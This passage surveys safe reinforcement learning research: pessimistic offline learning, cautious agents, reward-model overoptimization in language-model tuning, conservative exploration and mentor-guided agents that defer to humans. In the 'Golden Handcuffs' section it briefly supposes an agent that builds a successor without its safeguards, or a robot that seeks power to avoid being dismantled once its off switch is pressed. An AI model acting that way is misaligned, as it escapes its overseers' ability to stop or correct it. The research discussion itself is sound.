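Li and colleagues then tried the same idea on a safety benchmark. They deleted every recorded step that had a cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without a cost critic or a cost limit. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised safe method for each task, and costs were generally low except in tasks that involved moving in circles. They call these results preliminary. Their safety guarantee requires that the data contain only safe states and that some safe policy can stay within them. They also warn that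 if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour.

### Caution in unfamiliar situations

An agent may also meet situations after training that its data never covered. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) studied whether an agent could work out for itself what caution requires in such situations. In the first task, the agent saw images of handwritten digits. It earned 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 for naming it wrongly, while an eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothes and letters.

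The method first trains many neural networks to predict rewards, starting each from a different random point. Their predictions are similar for familiar images but tend to differ for unfamiliar ones. The agent then repeatedly draws N of the networks at random, finds the k that give its current policy the lowest value, and improves the policy against the average of those k. Setting k = N optimizes the policy for the average case, while k = 1 and N = 20 optimizes it for something close to the worst case.

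An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing images. A 1-of-20 policy prepared separately for each image asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters, but still with fewer than 2% of the familiar digits. The letters it did try to name, such as o and s, look like digits. A single 1-of-20 policy prepared for all the unfamiliar images together asked for help with only 29% of the clothes and at most 6% of the letters. The networks that are worst on average over thousands of images may not be the worst for any particular image.

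In a harder version, the agents sometimes received a signal that help was unavailable. When they did, the cautious policies never asked for it and instead chose digits that carried a smaller penalty for a wrong answer. Caution also depended on having enough training data. With noisy rewards and only 1% of the training images, the cautious policies did not ask for help, apparently because the networks had not yet learned that doing so reliably earned a reward.

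The researchers also built a small driving simulation in which obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but on the road in the test. Agents without the worst-case step almost always drove at full speed, while more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. In all these tasks, the agent was uncertain only about rewards. The method assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect its surroundings, so it doesn't yet cover a driver who is unsure whether the brakes will work on ice.

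### Language models and the limits of their reward models

Developers often tune language models with human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers the reward model rates highly. People don't normally judge these new answers during training, so an inflated rating can go uncorrected, as in offline learning.

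*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the lowest possible value to anything outside the reward model's training data. The reward model has a second output, which predicts the token (a word or part of a word) that would come next in those data. If a token has zero predicted probability at that point, the method sets its value to r_min/(1 − γ), the return from getting the lowest reward forever. All other tokens get the ordinary update. The more common remedy penalises every departure from the original language model, even where the reward model is reliable.

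Dai and colleagues tested the method by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training three smaller reward models on its judgements. A smaller model agreed with the large one in 75.91% of comparisons when answers stayed within the training data. Agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, when answers had at least one token outside the data. With most of the older methods, the small model's ratings kept rising during training while the large model's ratings stopped rising with them. With the new method, both kept rising, and its answers received the highest ratings from the large model at all three sizes of the smaller model.

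Dai and colleagues prove that the method reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. It cannot produce a better answer that needs an unsupported token. They also note that human preferences vary more than a model's, and that an unfamiliar question may have no supported answer.

### An allowance for experiments

An agent that can still act doesn't have to give up exploration altogether. Under conservative exploration, it may experiment as long as its total return stays close to that of a known baseline policy, such as the one a company already uses. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, require that after every episode k

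J(π₁) + ⋯ + J(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) · k · J(π_b),

where J is a policy's expected return, π_b is the baseline and α is the fraction of the baseline's return that the agent may sacrifice.

Suppose the baseline earns 100 per episode and α = 0.1. Each episode then adds 10 to the agent's allowance. If an untested policy might earn nothing, trying it could leave the agent 100 below the baseline, so the agent has to follow the baseline for nine episodes before trying the new policy in the tenth. If an experiment could leave it 10,000 below the baseline, the agent would have to wait until episode 1,000. Once the agent is confident that the new policy earns at least 90, it can use that policy in every episode.

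The true returns of the policies are unknown, so the agent picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, then uses pessimistic estimates to check the requirement. If the check fails, it follows the baseline for that episode. An earlier algorithm, CUCBVI, obtained both kinds of estimate from a set of plausible models of the environment. Daoudi and colleagues instead reweight past episodes by how likely each policy would have been to produce them, which also works with continuous states and actions.

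The agent has a proven high probability of never breaking the requirement. The extra regret comes from episodes in which it follows the baseline when it could have used the optimistic policy. This extra regret is larger when α is smaller, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. Regret from the optimistic policies grows at best as the square root of that number, so over a long run the requirement adds relatively little.

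The requirement limits the expected total, so a single episode can still go very badly. The analysis also assumes that every episode starts afresh. Without these resets, an agent that has built up a large allowance could use it on an action that ends in a trap, and no later episode would make up for the loss.

### The better action that a pessimist never takes

Suppose a data set contains 1,000 tries of action A, with an average reward of 0.5, and 5 tries of action B, with an average of 0.7, and that both averages equal the true values. With the penalty used above, A scores 0.40 and B scores −0.66, so the pessimistic learner chooses A. It then earns 0.2 less per step than it would with B, forever, as the greedy learner did earlier with the same two rewards.

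Letting the agent act does not solve the problem if it remains pessimistic. Each time it tries A, A's penalty shrinks, while B's stays the same. B would need about 106 tries to score higher than A does now, but the agent never tries it a sixth time. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that pessimistic policies avoid regions with little data even if the true value there might be high.

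Accepting this loss can make sense because five good results are only weak evidence against rare disasters. If B also had a 1% chance of losing 1,000, its true value would be about −9.3, and five tries would miss the danger 95% of the time. When the action could destroy a machine or harm a patient, giving up 0.2 per step may be reasonable. But if B can do no lasting harm and its reward is never below 0, another 101 tries would lose at most about 50, whereas avoiding B for a million steps loses 200,000. A mentor who already knows what B does could help the agent avoid both losses.

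Even for fixed data, pessimism isn't always the best choice. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that must choose one action using a data set in which some actions were tried more often than others. They proved that optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules all have the lowest possible worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. The worst case depends on the least-tried action, because a few tries are not enough to determine reliably whether it is the best action or a bad one. The researchers also proved that any algorithm that performs optimally in one environment does arbitrarily worse than the best strategy in some other environment.

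Xiao and colleagues still see a reason to favour pessimism, because it depends less on which actions the data happen to cover well. Suppose there are ten actions of different values, and the data contain many tries of five of them, chosen at random, and one try of each of the others. A pessimist does well if the five include a good action, whereas an optimist does well only if they include every action worse than some good one, because otherwise it may pick a bad action that the data barely cover. The limit on the loss is lower for the pessimist in at least 251 of the 252 ways to choose the five. The exception is when the five are the worst actions. With only two actions, neither approach has an advantage. These figures compare limits on the loss rather than actual losses, but simulations supported the conclusion. Data from people who were trying to do well should favour pessimism further.

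### Choosing how pessimistic to be

Buckman and colleagues multiply the penalty by a number α, which ranges from 0 (a greedy learner) to 1 (full pessimism). Their upper bound on the loss includes (1 + α) times the uncertainty about a good policy and (1 − α) times the highest uncertainty about any policy. If these uncertainties are 1 and 50, the two terms total 51 at α = 0 and 2 at α = 1. The bound is always lowest at α = 1, yet Buckman and colleagues say that the best α generally lies in between. Both can be true because the bound describes the worst environment that fits the data, and the real one is usually better.

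The effect of a penalty depends on what it measures as well as on its size. Some methods penalise a policy for departing from the one that collected the data, however much data there are. Suppose the data-collecting policy took the best action in only 1% of a billion steps. The learner has ten million examples of that action and hardly any uncertainty about it, but the penalty still pulls the learner towards the other actions. Buckman and colleagues show that such methods may not reach the optimal policy even with unlimited data. CQL also penalises departures from the data, but according to Kumar and colleagues, the penalty weight α that its guarantee requires shrinks as the data set grows.

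Agents that can still interact with their environment can adjust their pessimism during training. In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) subtract β times the average disagreement between critics from the critics' average estimate. If two critics give 10 and 14, the average is 12 and the disagreement is 4. Setting β = 0.5 gives 10, the same as taking the lower estimate, and β = 0.25 gives 11. Their method raises β when the targets seem too high and lowers it when they seem too low.

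In ten runs of two variants of Soft Actor-Critic, Cetin and Celiktutan found that the bias varied between tasks, stages of training and even runs of the same task. They conclude that no fixed penalty can suit every case. With their adjustable penalty, a simulated humanoid reached a score of 5,000 in fewer than 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic. They also developed a version that starts optimistic, to encourage exploration, and becomes less so during training.

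The method estimates the bias by comparing the targets with the critics' own values for recorded actions, assuming that those values are right on average. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for neural networks, because bias in the targets can spread to the values they are compared with. A learner with a fixed data set also can't check whether its penalty for an action is too large if the data don't include a result for that action.

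## Can a mentor supply what a cautious learner cannot safely find out?

A mentor who already knows what an untried action does can spare the learner the risk of trying it. In the button example, an agent that earns 0.5 per step can't find out alone whether the button is good without risking everything it has. If a mentor knows, the agent can find out without loss by letting the mentor act for one step and seeing whether the mentor presses the button.

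Suppose the mentor doesn't know either, and always leaves buttons alone. An agent that learns only by copying this mentor earns 0.5 per step forever. If the button was good, that is half the optimal return, but it matches the mentor's. Most work on mentors therefore measures regret against the mentor's return, and doesn't require the agent to exceed it. The agent must also ask for help less and less often, since it could trivially match the mentor by always handing over control, but would never do better.

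In the designs below, the mentor acts in the agent's place. A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the mentor can recognise every risky action, but they doubt that a mentor always can. A careful mechanic, for example, has never tried most of the ways to wreck an engine, but might not recognise all of them in advance. A mentor who takes over only needs to know one safe action.

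### An advisor who stays out of traps

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, proved that a modest advisor can be enough to recover the optimal return even when there are traps. At each step the agent either acts or delegates the step to the advisor, and then observes what the advisor did and what happened. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two things are true in every state:

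- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the long-run value the agent can still achieve, so it never enters a trap.
- With a probability above ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for a sufficiently far-sighted agent.

Such an advisor can be very poor in other ways. A choice among ten slot machines has no traps, so an advisor who picks at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would lose return at the same rate forever.

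Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a full algorithm. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It then does the following:

1. As in Thompson sampling, it draws a hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
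3. It updates the probabilities from everything it observes, including the advisor's choices, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

On its own, step 1 would eventually lead the agent to press every button. The check in step 2 prevents this.

The agent doesn't have to delegate for long, because each delegation gives it evidence. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the agent wants to take an action that the advisor would take more than 10% of the time under the drawn hypothesis, but never under another one. If the advisor takes the action even once, the agent can rule out the other hypothesis. If the advisor doesn't take it in 44 delegations in the same state, the drawn hypothesis becomes implausible, because the chance of this under that hypothesis is less than 1%.

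With suitable settings, the regret per step is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and with high probability the agent delegates on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times in total. If 1 − γ falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, the agent looks 10,000 times as far ahead, the bound on its regret per step falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the number of delegations rises about tenfold. This regret is measured against the optimal policy, so an advisor who takes the best action one time in ten can lead the agent to the optimal return.

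The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list. The limit on regret grows roughly like N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so having a hundred times as many raises the limit about a thousandfold. The designer must also fix the discount factor in advance, because the threshold and the length of the intervals depend on it.

The theorem covers environments with traps, although Michael Cohen commented on the 2017 version that it seemed to cover only ergodic ones. His reason was that the proof assumes every state can be reached from the starting state. This assumption excludes only states that the agent could never get to, so a trap that the agent can reach remains in the environment.

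An advisor needs to know less here than in an earlier setting, where the agent couldn't see the rewards and the advisor had to choose the optimal action more often than any other. Kosoy still calls the requirement unrealistic for humans in the real world. It assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe, which excludes the case that interests Kosoy most, where people want an AI system's help with a catastrophe they can't prevent themselves.

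### When doing nothing is also dangerous

A later extension of the theory covers environments where catastrophe is a threat by default. It divides states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe may happen at any step, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. The advisor must still be sane in safe states, but in dangerous states it is allowed to lose some long-run value at each step.

Suppose entering the right n-digit binary code averts a catastrophe and entering a wrong one causes it. At each step there is also a chance of about 1/n⁵ that the catastrophe happens anyway. The advisor can usually tell whether a complete code is right, but it doesn't know how to find the right one, so it types and deletes digits at random. Searching alone takes it about 2ⁿ steps, so for large n it almost certainly fails. The agent knows that the right code is one of a fixed number of candidates, so it can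 type each one and let the advisor decide whether to enter it.

As n grows, the agent's chance of catastrophe goes to zero, while the advisor's goes to one. An agent can therefore be much more capable than its advisor and still depend on the advisor's judgement. But the proven upper bound on the agent's chance of catastrophe shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so n has to be 10,000 times as large for the bound to fall to a tenth. The optimal policy's chance of catastrophe shrinks much faster, like n^(−4).

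### Asking when there is something to learn

Kosoy's agent needs a short list of possible environments, but Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, considers every computable environment. It also has a set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy. Mentee usually takes the action it believes has the highest expected return, and it explores only by handing control to the mentor.

The difficulty is deciding when to hand over. Mentee works out how much it expects its beliefs to change if it watches the mentor for m steps, for every m. Its probability of deferring at step t is

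β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m)·V(m, k)},

where k runs from 0 to m − 1 (or to t, if that is smaller). V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant that sets how readily it asks. The weights add up to at most 1, so β is a valid probability. Including the recent past means that a promising stretch of mentoring has a reasonable chance of running its full length, which matters when a useful lesson takes many steps.

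An agent tends to learn less from each new try as it gains experience. For a slot machine that pays either 0 or 1 with an unknown probability, the expected information gain from another try is roughly proportional to 1/n after n tries.

Cohen and colleagues prove that β goes to zero with probability 1. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, measured as entropy, so the information it can expect to gain is also finite. If β kept returning to some positive level, that expected gain would grow without limit. They also prove that, if Mentee's horizon stays bounded, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen if it followed the mentor, and it would do so if that were better than its own plan.

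Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee starts from the agent's current position, so it doesn't rule out traps. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mentee is safe only while exploring. At other times, its beliefs about a situation it has never seen could be wrong, and it could destroy itself by taking the action it estimates to be best.

An approximate version of Mentee ran on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares, all at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. Each square also had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor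 on 6.7% of steps.

This was a favourable test because Mentee knew that any unseen square might be a trap and how bad traps were. Seeking reward alone therefore gave it good reason to stay on familiar squares. An agent unaware that a certain kind of disaster exists wouldn't have that protection.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, April 2026) tries to protect the agent both when it explores and when it pursues reward. The agent is a version of AIXI, so it gives every computable environment some prior probability. True rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs also allow for rewards as low as −L, for a large number L. After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent expects them to continue. It then believes that trying something new could raise its rewards only slightly, but might bring a reward of −L at every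 step.

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the highest value it expects to achieve falls to −1, on a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. It doesn't try to work out which new things are dangerous. Suppose the agent gives probability q to receiving a reward of −L forever. Its value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)q, which reaches −1 when q = 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, a 0.1% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

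There can be one mentor or several. At each step t, if no mentor is partway through a turn, the agent does the following:

1. If its value is −1 or lower, it lets any mentor take this step.
2. Whatever its value, with probability t^(−1/3) it picks a mentor at random and hands over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected return.

The random turns are needed because a greedy agent might never discover that a mentor has a better strategy. They get longer over time so that the agent can see the later benefits of a strategy, but they become rarer. With γ = 0.99, the chance of starting a random turn at step one million is 1%, and a turn lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor still controls the agent about 70% of the time. That share falls to about 26% after a billion steps and 4% after a trillion.

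The safety handovers are limited too. Their expected number, however long the agent runs, is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. With L = 1,999, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, this is about 14 million steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen describe the agent's regret as order T^(2/3+ε), for any ε > 0. Regret here is the number of the first T steps at which the agent's value is at least ε below that of the best mentor, ignoring mentors it hardly ever picks. This number grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so the agent is almost always nearly as good as its best mentor, or better. The sum of the shortfalls has a weaker bound, of order T^(5/6) up to logarithmic factors, but the average shortfall per step still tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter gave no such rates for their earlier mentor-guided agent. As with Mentee, though, the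 comparison starts from the agent's current position.

### Nothing simple for the first time

A separate theorem deals with safety. Let E be any event that a computer program could detect from the agent's history, such as a particular sequence of actions, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects it. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant, the agent never causes E while pursuing reward until a mentor has caused it first.

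The proof reverses the argument against the asymptotically optimal agents, with hell in place of heaven. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until E happens, then gives −L forever. The agent's experience can't rule that environment out until E happens. If E has a short description, so does the extra rule, so the environment keeps a noticeable share of the agent's belief. If L is large enough, that share gives any action that causes E a value below −1. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a similar threat of hell to keep an agent from trying anything new, but this agent has mentors to try new things for it.

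The theorem covers all sufficiently simple events at once, so nobody has to list them in advance. But each additional bit in an event's description doubles the required L, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious about everything. The theorem also doesn't give the size of C.

The protection weakens as precedents accumulate. While pursuing reward, the agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

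n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C),

with logarithms to base 2. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the event must already have happened 36 times before the agent can cause it itself.

Ebtekar and Cohen list several limits of their own work. The agent treats good and bad novelties alike, so if a superhuman achievement is a simple event that no mentor could bring about, the agent won't bring it about either. More capable or adventurous mentors might help, if someone can verify that they are safe. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

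The agent also plans as if it would never hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it to a robot designed to believe that its off switch does nothing. Such a robot has no reason to stop people from pressing the switch, but it may learn that people dismantle robots that keep moving after the switch is pressed, and seek power to avoid being dismantled. They expect their agent to be more robust because its own loss of confidence triggers the handover.

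### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help, without using beliefs about whole environments. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, so the chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. Even with a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is only 37%. The paper therefore requires the agent's total chance of survival, not just its average payoff, to approach the mentor's as T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

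The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new cases. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its payoff differs from what the mentor's choice in the current situation would earn by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, the assumption would fail for a description that recorded only the size.

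Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has one right action out of two, and knowing it reveals nothing about the other sections. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

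The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. One such class is the rules that brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some unknown distance, provided the situations aren't too concentrated around that distance. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, then finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. Mistakes are rare because the algorithm usually predicts the mentor correctly, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

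If n numbers describe each situation, the agent's total shortfall in survival probability over T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the agent asks the mentor for help at most about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1 and a million rounds, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem.

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may earn very little, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can. Their agent cannot reset, and it faces infinitely many states, some of which may be traps. They measure its performance by regret, which is the reward the mentor would have earned by acting from the start minus the reward the agent earns.

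The proof shows that any agent that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns a high reward. The earlier theorem holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so Plaut and colleagues can choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving to different states. If the agent's total shortfall is at most R for all such payoffs, the probability that its path becomes much worse than the mentor's is at most about R. An agent that leaves the mentor's path loses at most 1 per step for T steps, so the regret is at most (T + 1)R. R goes to zero as T grows, so the regret per step does too.

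Regret and the number of questions are both at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for a similar problem in which every mistake was recoverable, so with a mentor, irreversible mistakes don't make the exponent worse. But the exponent is close to 1 unless n is small. To cut the regret per step to a tenth, the agent needs 10,000 times as many steps if n = 1, and 10²² times as many if n = 10.

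### What each agent asks of its mentor

| Agent | What the mentor must be like | How often the agent asks | Return secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative agent (Kosoy) | Never enters a trap; takes a best action with probability above ε | About (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times in total | The optimal return, to within about (1 − γ)^(1/4) per step |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Safe to explore with; has a policy the agent considers possible | Ever more rarely, at no known rate | Eventually at least the mentor's, from the agent's current position |
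| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Never causes a disaster | On about T^(2/3) · log T of the first T steps | Nearly the best mentor's or more, from the current position, on all but about T^(2/3+ε) steps |
| Catastrophe avoider (Plaut and colleagues) | Almost always safe; has a learnable policy whose choices carry over to similar cases | About T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times | No return, but nearly the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
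| Agent with one life (Plaut and colleagues) | Has a learnable policy whose choices carry over to similar cases | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times | Nearly the mentor's return from the start |

Only Kosoy's theorem guarantees the optimal return from the start, and it needs the strongest assumptions about what the agent knows beforehand. The return of Plaut and colleagues' one-life agent is also measured from the start, but the agent never uses the rewards it receives, so it has no way to improve on its mentor. Mentee and the Golden Handcuffs agent do pursue reward and may outperform their mentors. This freedom leaves Mentee with no protection when it acts on its own, while the Golden Handcuffs agent is protected against only simple new disasters.

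### When the mentor makes mistakes

Matching a mentor is of little use if the mentor is dangerous. If the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up the application if no such mentor exists. Their theorem also limits how quickly the agent's safety can fall behind the mentor's, so it is still informative about the period before the mentor fails.

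An occasional slip can do more harm than this suggests, because the agent learns from it. Suppose an action leads to a trap one time in ten, and Kosoy's advisor takes it once by mistake without being trapped. The agent assumes that the advisor never takes unsafe actions, so it rules out every hypothesis on which the action is unsafe, including the true one. It may then take the action repeatedly. A single slip does less harm with the Golden Handcuffs agent, because it adds only one precedent.

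Having several mentors helps with return but not with safety. The Golden Handcuffs agent does about as well as the best mentor, but its protection against an event ends once any mentor has caused that event often enough. Ebtekar and Cohen add that each mentor takes over in whatever situation the agent and the other mentors have left. A good pilot who would never have flown into a storm may still crash if the autopilot hands over control in the middle of one.

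### When the mentor doesn't know the best policy

A mediocre mentor is less of a problem than a dangerous one, as long as the mentor sometimes does the right thing. Kosoy's advisor can be wrong nine times out of ten. Mentee's mentor walked at random but still led Mentee to rewards, which Mentee then collected much more efficiently than the mentor did.

An agent can't learn from its mentor that an action is good if the mentor never takes it, as when some buttons are good but the mentor never presses any. Kosoy's theorem rules this case out by assumption, and Plaut and colleagues' agent learns not to press. Mentee might press if its other experience suggested that the button was good, but it would then be taking the risk that the mentor was there to remove. Cohen and colleagues know of no guarantee that holds in every computable environment, doesn't doom the agent, and is stronger than matching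 a mentor, though they think one might exist.

They also suggest a different kind of help, modelled on parents, who don't make all of a child's choices but arrange the surroundings so that most mistakes are reversible. The child may break an arm but not a neck, and learns which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Can anyone build such an agent?

Mentee and the Golden Handcuffs agent, as defined, can't run on any computer because they weigh all computable environments. The grid experiment used a much smaller set, in which each square was empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap. The program also planned only six steps ahead. Ebtekar and Cohen mention evidence that neural networks share some of the universal prior's preference for simple explanations, and hope that developers could train one to be pessimistic in the same way. They haven't tested this, and call for experiments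 on whether any setting of L makes an agent both safe enough and useful enough.

Kosoy's algorithm is computable, but it must track every hypothesis, and a realistic list would be enormous. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm uses no hypotheses about the environment, but it keeps a weight for each of a large set of candidate policies. If the policy class has a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of 10, approximating the class to within 1% may take up to (41/0.01)¹⁰ policies, or about 10³⁶.

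Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation and has to measure exactly how far each new situation is from earlier ones, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. They suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole space by asking. It would then ask fewer questions, but it would still have to notice when a situation differs from everything in the records. If it mistook a new danger for a familiar case, it wouldn't ask for help, however good the mentor was.
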